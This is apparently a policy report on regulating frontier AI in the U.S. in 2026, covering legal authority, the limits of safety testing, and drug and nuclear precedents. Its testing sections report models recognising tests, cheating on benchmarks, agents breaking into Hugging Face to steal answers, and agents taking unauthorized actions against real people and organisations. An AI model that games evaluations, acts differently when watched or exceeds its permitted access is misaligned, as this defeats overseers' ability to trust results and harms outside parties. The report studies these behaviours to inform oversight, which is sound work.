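A president could also turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure military supplies. The act lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defense. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI to make developers tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they were protecting its parameters, and how it had performed in safety tests.

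This was only a duty to report. Companies did not have to run any particular test, and the government could not hold back a model whose results looked bad. Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

Opponents argued that the act is meant for defense supplies and emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product. His defenders could reply that the Commerce Department has long used the same power to survey industries, from shipbuilding to microchips. An occasional survey of AI developers therefore seems more likely to survive a court challenge than a permanent reporting system. Stopping a release would be harder still to justify. The act's strongest powers let the government require companies to fill its orders first and direct the distribution of scarce goods, and it would be strange to use them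 to block the release of a finished product. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

### Why a lasting authority probably needs a statute

One emergency order under existing law might survive a legal challenge, but a permanent body that examined every frontier model would face a harder test under the "major questions" doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Control over frontier AI would very likely qualify, since a recent funding round valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

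The government could reply that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give presidents discretion. That reply looked weaker after February 2026, when the Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, even though the case concerned foreign trade.

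Courts still defer to the government on some security decisions. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided federal appeals court upheld the exclusion. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. But choosing what the military buys is a much narrower power than deciding what the public may use.

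A second difficulty is that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They had done so for forty years under a case called *Chevron*, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what the law means. If the Commerce Department argued that answering a prompt "releases" a model, a court could reject the argument even if it was reasonable.

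This makes careful drafting more important, but Congress can still regulate AI. The Court said in the same decision that Congress may expressly leave some matters to an agency's discretion. A law could tell a testing authority to define "frontier model" and revise the definition as models improve. Judges also still tend to defer to agencies on technical findings, such as whether a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

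The First Amendment objection is different because a statute can't override it. A developer could argue that its code is speech and that a rule against releasing it without permission is censorship in advance, which courts treat with great suspicion. Some precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

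Model parameters have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's code, because people read source code to learn how a program works, while almost nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does when someone runs it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but upheld the law on national-security grounds.

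Whether a model's answers count as speech is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Another court might disagree, especially since users have their own right to receive information. A testing law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered abilities, such as writing working attack code, and not a model's opinions. It could also include the protections that the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965, such as quick decisions and prompt review by a judge.

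### A fast power without rules

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with a dozen questions about the shutdown. They asked what evidence supported it, who had tested the models, whether other companies' models had faced the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether the department had skipped a public notice process that the 2018 act requires.

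A regulator with published rules would have answered most of these questions in advance. Anthropic had no published standard to meet or agreed test to pass. It also had little chance of an ordinary appeal, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Someone could still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion did, but such a case is harder to win.

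These gaps left room for suspicion about the administration's motives. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The later delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI received a request and still had a limited launch, while Anthropic faced a worldwide shutdown. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the models' risks justified that difference.

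Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favoritism.

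Some critics enjoyed the irony of Anthropic complaining about regulation after asking for it. Kahn was more sympathetic, since a secret letter is close to the opposite of what the company had requested. The harder problem is keeping the government able to act quickly. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, officials would have been right to act that evening, and a procedure that took months would have been useless. A law could let the government stop a model immediately for a few days, provided it then had to show its evidence to a judge.

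## Can tests show whether a frontier model is safe, and in time?

Tests can show that a frontier model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it is safe, because a clean result may mean only that the testers asked the wrong questions or that the model recognized the test and behaved differently. A month is enough time to run useful tests of what a model can do. But by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face at that earlier stage.

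### From a worry to a verdict

An evaluator starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack on a power company, works out which skills an attacker would need, and builds tasks that require those skills at several levels of difficulty. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses four levels for hacking, from tasks a technical non-expert could do up to expert work. Separate scores for each level are more useful than one average, because a model that solves only the easiest tasks adds little to what criminals can already do.

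Next, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance, with good tools, plenty of time and no filters. The highest settings do not always give the best results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to the lower "high" setting, so a tester who had tried only "max" would have underrated the model.

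Safeguards can also distort a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 through ten tests, the safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model. That score describes the product customers get rather than the model's full ability, so evaluators test the safeguards separately by having people try to get past them.

Finally, the evaluator compares the results with a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship, Sol, as "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. None reached "High" for improving AI itself. OpenAI set these thresholds and decided which models met them, so a public authority would need its own thresholds.

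The government's voluntary review has a similar weakness, because the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, though the extra step would take time.

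### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A model's failure in a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better tools. It is just as hard to show that safeguards work, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much assurance a clean record provides.

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all n requests is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 refusals, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model handled 10 million requests of the same kind a day, it could fail up to 10,000 times daily.

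The true number of failures a day might be zero, but the trials can't rule out 10,000. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. If each trial took an agent an hour, that would mean running about 42,000 copies of the model continuously for 30 days.

Even then, the calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions provide far less evidence than 3,000 different questions. It also assumes that the test requests resemble what real users send, that the testers notice every failure, and that the model doesn't change afterwards.

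An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption about real users. A particular wording might get past the safeguards but appear only once in a billion ordinary requests. Random trials would almost certainly miss it, and the failure rate for ordinary users would be tiny. But anyone who found the wording could use it every time and post it online for others.

Testers respond by attacking the safeguards themselves, but afterwards they can report only how hard they tried. Testers spent thousands of hours on such attacks before Fable 5's launch, yet Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days.

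### Models that recognize a test

The calculation also depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and many models can tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The main measure is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

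Because the researchers asked the models directly, these scores are probably an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering internal signals linked to test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds that test awareness measurably affects safety in open models. But its six measures of awareness barely agree, so a regulator could learn little from a single awareness score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier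 model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would be unreliable.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Counted turn by turn, 6.8% showed these signs, while the model voiced a suspicion in only 1.1%. Anthropic thought the rate low enough that it still understood the model's behavior reasonably well, but someone who read only the model's words would have missed most of these signs. Outside testers of commercial models usually can't look inside them, though a law could require companies to allow it.

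### Models that cheat

Cheating can create the opposite problem by making a model look more capable than it is. In late 2025 the government's testing center, CAISI, used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found the answer online in three cases and OpenAI's older o3 did so in one. On a set of 498 real software bugs, o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five tasks without properly fixing the bug. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. It swamped the server with random data instead, and the grading program counted that as a success.

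Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the center's tests. Attempts were more common, and all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess an answer at least once. The center's staff checked the successful cases by hand, but warned that the tool could have missed others.

By June 2026, the result of an evaluation could depend on how the testers counted cheating by the model. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

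METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores, that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied those other scores, although the evaluation was meant to be independent.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it covers, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

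AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing results on what models can do. This makes the results more reliable but delays them. AISI warns that pressure to keep pace with new releases could leave too little time for the checks.

### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with its usual filters off to measure its models' maximum capability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had gotten onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

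GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI discovered its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behavior.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The models mistook the real world for a test, which is the reverse of test recognition.

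The models reacted differently when there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This is weak evidence that newer models behave better, because each model had a different task.

AISI, a government tester, had similar trouble. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

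AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice, so the agents had not escaped from anything. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no monitoring designed to catch such behavior as it happened. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own on the day AISI published its findings.

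A testing authority would therefore need secure facilities, along with staff or software to monitor each test in real time. It should also treat such accidents as evidence about the models. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain, according to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

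### Thirty days, and what falls outside them

If five companies each released a major model every three months, there would be 20 reviews a year. If every review took the full 30 days that the June order allows, fewer than two would be under way at a time, on average. A well-staffed office could manage this, although releases tend to bunch together. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI began sharing GPT-5.6 with its partners less than three weeks later.

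A harder problem is that companies keep changing their models after the tests. Anthropic changed how one set of Fable 5's safeguards behaved within two days of launch, according to its revised system card (Anthropic, 2026). Three weeks after the launch, it added the classifier that blocks Amazon's bypass. Changes like that can make a model safer, and a new 30-day review for each one would delay them. A rule could let safety fixes go out immediately but require new tests when a company retrains a model, gives it powerful new tools or weakens a filter.

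A longer review before release would not help with models that a company uses only internally. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorized message boards during training as early as May, two months before the break-in. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the voluntary federal tests of hacking ability. Those tests were not designed to check whether a company can control the agents already working in its own systems.

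### Making up for what tests miss

Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from failures the tests missed. If the failure rate were 0.1%, a trial with 10,000 uses a day would produce about ten failures a day, instead of the 10,000 a day from a full release, and all would be among users the company could identify. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in stages, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6. But the early users are trusted partners with little reason to try the tricks a criminal would, so a staged release can still miss a rare way around the safeguards.

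Testing can also continue after release, with software that monitors how people and agents use the model. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, but it had turned them off for the test. That is a good argument for monitoring a model as closely inside the company as in public use, even when the filters that block its actions have to be off.

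A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might argue that a model lacks the skill to cause some harm, or that monitors would catch it in time. The developer then has to explain why a clean test result is evidence of safety. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a modest step in this direction. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Safety cases have an obvious weakness, since the developer writes the argument and holds most of the evidence.

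These arguments can also become less convincing as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehavior requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide.

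Compulsory incident reports would provide evidence that planned tests don't. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have become public if Anthropic had kept quiet. Public databases of AI incidents, such as the one that includes the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), can list only what somebody discloses.

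A reporting law would have to cover accidents during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two House members introduced on 23 July, would require reports of some serious events only when they happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. All the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described above happened during tests.

Inspectors can examine a developer's practices as well as its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. METR (2026) considers this much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned models than a single assessment at public release. METR is judging its own method, but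 the Hugging Face incident supports its view, since the main model involved was never going to be released.

A second exercise ran from August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes questions including whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. A good answer to that question would depend on access logs, staffing and alarms as much as on the model's test scores.

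Companies now negotiate the terms of this kind of inspection. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

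## What do drug and nuclear regulation show about approval before use?

American companies need the government's permission to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. Both systems show that approval before use can work for a dangerous technology, although each caused delays. Drug reviewers can measure what a pill does to patients, and reactor engineers can calculate how a core overheats, but AI testers have no method as dependable. The closest precedent for AI may be the drug law in force from 1938 to 1962, which was milder than today's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules and gave officials a deadline for objecting to an unsafe drug.

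### From snake oil to thalidomide

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require anyone to test a new drug for safety, and the government could act against a medicine only after it was on sale. In 1916 federal chemists found that Clark Stanley's snake oil was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine, as Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger.

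Selling a poisonous drug without testing it was legal. The FDA could seize "Elixir Sulfanilamide" only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If its maker, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and with local officials' help they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

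A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the period. It passed in June 1938 with a new requirement that companies show a drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it didn't object in time, the company could sell the drug without its explicit approval.

That law kept thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the company's application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the review period. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. But the company had also given thalidomide to American doctors for experimental use, which the government barely regulated. The danger to Americans came mainly from testing, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a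 test.

Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which Peltzman (1973) describes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A company now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA no longer had a deadline, so a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The FDA could also stop or change a clinical trial, a power that dealt directly with the thalidomide problem. The effectiveness rule came from Senate hearings, begun in 1959, about companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value.

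### Who runs the tests, and who pays?

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals before testing it on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company runs and pays for the trials under FDA rules, then submits a huge file of results for the agency's staff to review.

The government's AI testing center does much of its testing itself. An approval law could instead require developers to run standard tests and submit the records, so that a small government staff could check them and repeat a sample of the tests. This would be riskier for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians all observe drug trials. A developer can test a model on its own servers without any outsider knowing, so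 the government could not rely on submitted records alone.

The FDA has more leverage before approval than after it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to do further studies. An AI regulator that let a company release a model now and finish the tests later could expect similar trouble, unless the permission expired automatically.

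Drug companies have also paid fees toward the government's reviews since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Fees of various kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget. Charging the same fee for 20 frontier models a year would raise $86 million, which is about what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute and more than eight times the American center's regular appropriation.

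Fees would solve the center's money problem but make it depend on the companies it tests. Hundreds of drug companies share the FDA's bill, while an AI authority might have only five or six large payers. Congress also has to keep renewing such fees, and the current drug fees expire in September 2027, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. As earlier deadlines approached, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026). Fees also don't guarantee a full staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that in November the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of employees in 2025.

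### The drug lag

Critics soon blamed the 1962 law for a "drug lag", meaning fewer new medicines and longer waits for those that arrived. Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law. Peltzman then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

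McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed the study in a comment with the same title. Peltzman's results call for caution partly because his model relies on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions, but companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which didn't have the 1962 rules. Still, the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71. The law probably caused a substantial part of the American decline, but Peltzman's claim that it caused all of it is too strong.

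The 5–10% figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing AI. Peltzman's paper left out the law's effects on drug safety, but the main reason to test frontier models is to prevent rare disasters. The paper also compares the 1962 system with the 1938 one, which already required a safety review before sale. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year under the 1938 system. Peltzman's results are therefore mainly evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness and allowing reviews without a deadline. An AI testing law could set a deadline, and it wouldn't need to require proof of effectiveness because customers can judge for themselves whether a model writes good software.

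Approval can also favor large companies. By 1976, the estimated cost of developing a new drug had risen to $24 million, 10 to 20 times its level in the early 1960s, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation was a major reason for higher costs, and that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. Frontier AI is already concentrated because training is expensive, and a law that also covered smaller developers could give the biggest companies another advantage.

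### What the fees changed

The 1992 user fees show that a regulator can get faster without lowering its formal standards. The FDA took an average of 31.3 months to approve a new drug from 1985 to 1992 and 20.8 months from 1993 to 1996 (Cantor, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, 1997). The fees helped the agency increase its number of medical and scientific reviewers by about 77%, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The median approval time is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

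The fees may not explain all of the drop in approval times. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that approval took an average of 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 and 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Some of the 1992 applications benefited from the fees, but approval times seem to have started falling before the new reviewers arrived. Hamilton (1996), testifying for GAO, said that American and British approval times were about equal by then.

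Faster reviews may have let through more unsafe drugs. The share of newly approved drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after. The change looks much larger over shorter periods, from 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that too few drugs were withdrawn to show a real increase, which is a fair objection, especially to the four-year comparison.

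Reviews are also only a small part of the wait. Cantor reports that human trials took an average of 4.4 years in the 1970s and 6.1 years in the early 1990s, which more than cancelled the time saved on reviews. AI can be tested faster because testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. But even the FDA's 12-month median would be far too slow for a company that releases a major model every three months, since the company would have three newer models before the agency decided on the first.

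### The proposal for an "FDA for AI"

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like system for AI that would weigh the risks and benefits of large releases. The idea reached the White House in May 2026, when Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that new models should be released after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Later that month Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed in June states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

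Supporters like the incentives that approval creates. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that wealthy technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense, but a company that can't sell its product without approval has a strong reason to produce the evidence a regulator wants. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company will need approval for future products, so even a profitable one has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. A frontier developer would have the same reason, since it would need approval for a new model every few months.

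Opponents expect the regulator to slow innovation and serve established companies or politicians. Thierer and Chilson make the free-market case against licensing in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. In July 2026 the Cato Institute warned that an AI approval agency could punish companies the government disliked, which is especially worrying for products that generate speech. But Cato also thought the informal controls on Fable 5 were in some ways worse than formal licensing, and urged Congress to write a clear and limited process into law. Its opposition to an FDA for AI therefore leaves room for some testing authority.

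Carpenter and Ezell mainly question whether frontier AI is enough like a drug for the same kind of approval to work. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or give it new tools. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, whereas people use one AI model for tax returns, software and chemistry homework. Drug reviewers also know many of the likely harms in advance. They can measure liver damage in thousands of patients and estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has comparable statistics on how often a model will help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control.

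These differences make it hard to certify that a model is safe in general. Testing for a specific danger, such as whether a model could substantially help with a biological attack, still requires difficult judgments, but it is much more like the 1938 safety review.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Nuclear power began as a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress opened it to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety, while it continued to make nuclear weapons. Officials feared losing to the Soviet Union. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned of a "nuclear power race" in which energy-hungry countries would side with the Soviet Union if it won. The fullest account of what followed is *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker 2000), by the official historian of the AEC's successor.

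A company needed a permit from the commission to build a reactor, then a licence to load the fuel and start it up. Because the technology was new, officials judged each design separately and let construction begin before they had settled every safety question. They could demand changes before granting the licence, but by then the company had spent heavily on the plant.

A 1956 application from a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison showed how the commission's two jobs could conflict. The group wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers reported that there was too little information to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking.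 The commission approved construction by three votes to one and refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report. One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for better evidence "might delay a very important program". Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but without a significant release of radiation.

One good result of the decision was that in 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent, required it to publish its reports on reactor applications, and ordered public hearings. The commission disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as government accident insurance for the industry. Congress could similarly require outside experts to review the AI testers' findings and publish whatever is safe to disclose. Officials could still overrule the experts, but they would have to do so publicly.

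In the 1960s, utilities ordered nuclear plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when the largest they had run were around 200. AI developers also build larger systems before anyone knows exactly how they will behave, but nuclear engineers at least knew which failure to look for. If a reactor lost its cooling water, the remaining heat could melt the core, so plants had emergency systems to pump in more water.

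In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested this idea on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break that had drained the coolant. The model crudely imitated a real reactor, but the test exposed a weakness in the methods experts used to predict an accident. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. It was under pressure to license plants faster and was seeking President Nixon's support for breeder reactors.

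By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Our History*. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon also hoped a specialized agency would license plants faster. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. A separate agency took over energy research and development and later became part of the Energy Department (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

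### Why reactors became slow and expensive

Some of the delay came from a staff shortage. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, so each employee had between four and five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. An AI testing law that required many more reviews without paying for reviewers would probably produce the same complaints about bureaucracy.

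Delays and costs grew much larger in the 1970s and 1980s, and people still disagree about how much regulation was to blame. Critics blame safety rules that changed during construction, especially after part of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Defenders of the rules blame poor management, high interest rates and the use of a different design for almost every plant. They also point out that utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed.

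The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia support parts of both arguments. In 2012 the NRC gave them a combined licence for construction and operation, which avoided the old two-step procedure. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Most of the delay came after the licence was issued. Detailed designs were unfinished when work began, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. But builders also needed the NRC's permission for many changes to the approved design.

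Congress and the White House have since tried to speed up the NRC. In a 2024 law, Congress directed it to license reactors efficiently and avoid unnecessary limits on nuclear power. In May 2025, Trump ordered it, in Executive Order 14300, to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Work under the order and some other activities continued when a lapse in funding shut down the NRC later that year, according to the NRC's *Atomic Energy Commission* web page.

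A fixed deadline would be useful in an AI law too, provided a model stayed off the market if the company had withheld evidence. Otherwise a developer could withhold evidence until the deadline passed and then release the model. Rules for changes after approval would matter even more than they did at Vogtle, because developers change their models often.

### Can the Commerce Department do both jobs?

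The Commerce Department has two jobs that resemble the AEC's. It promotes American business, and a July 2025 executive order put it in charge of a program to increase exports of American AI. It also houses the center that tests American models. The center itself has conflicting duties, since it must both look for dangers and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

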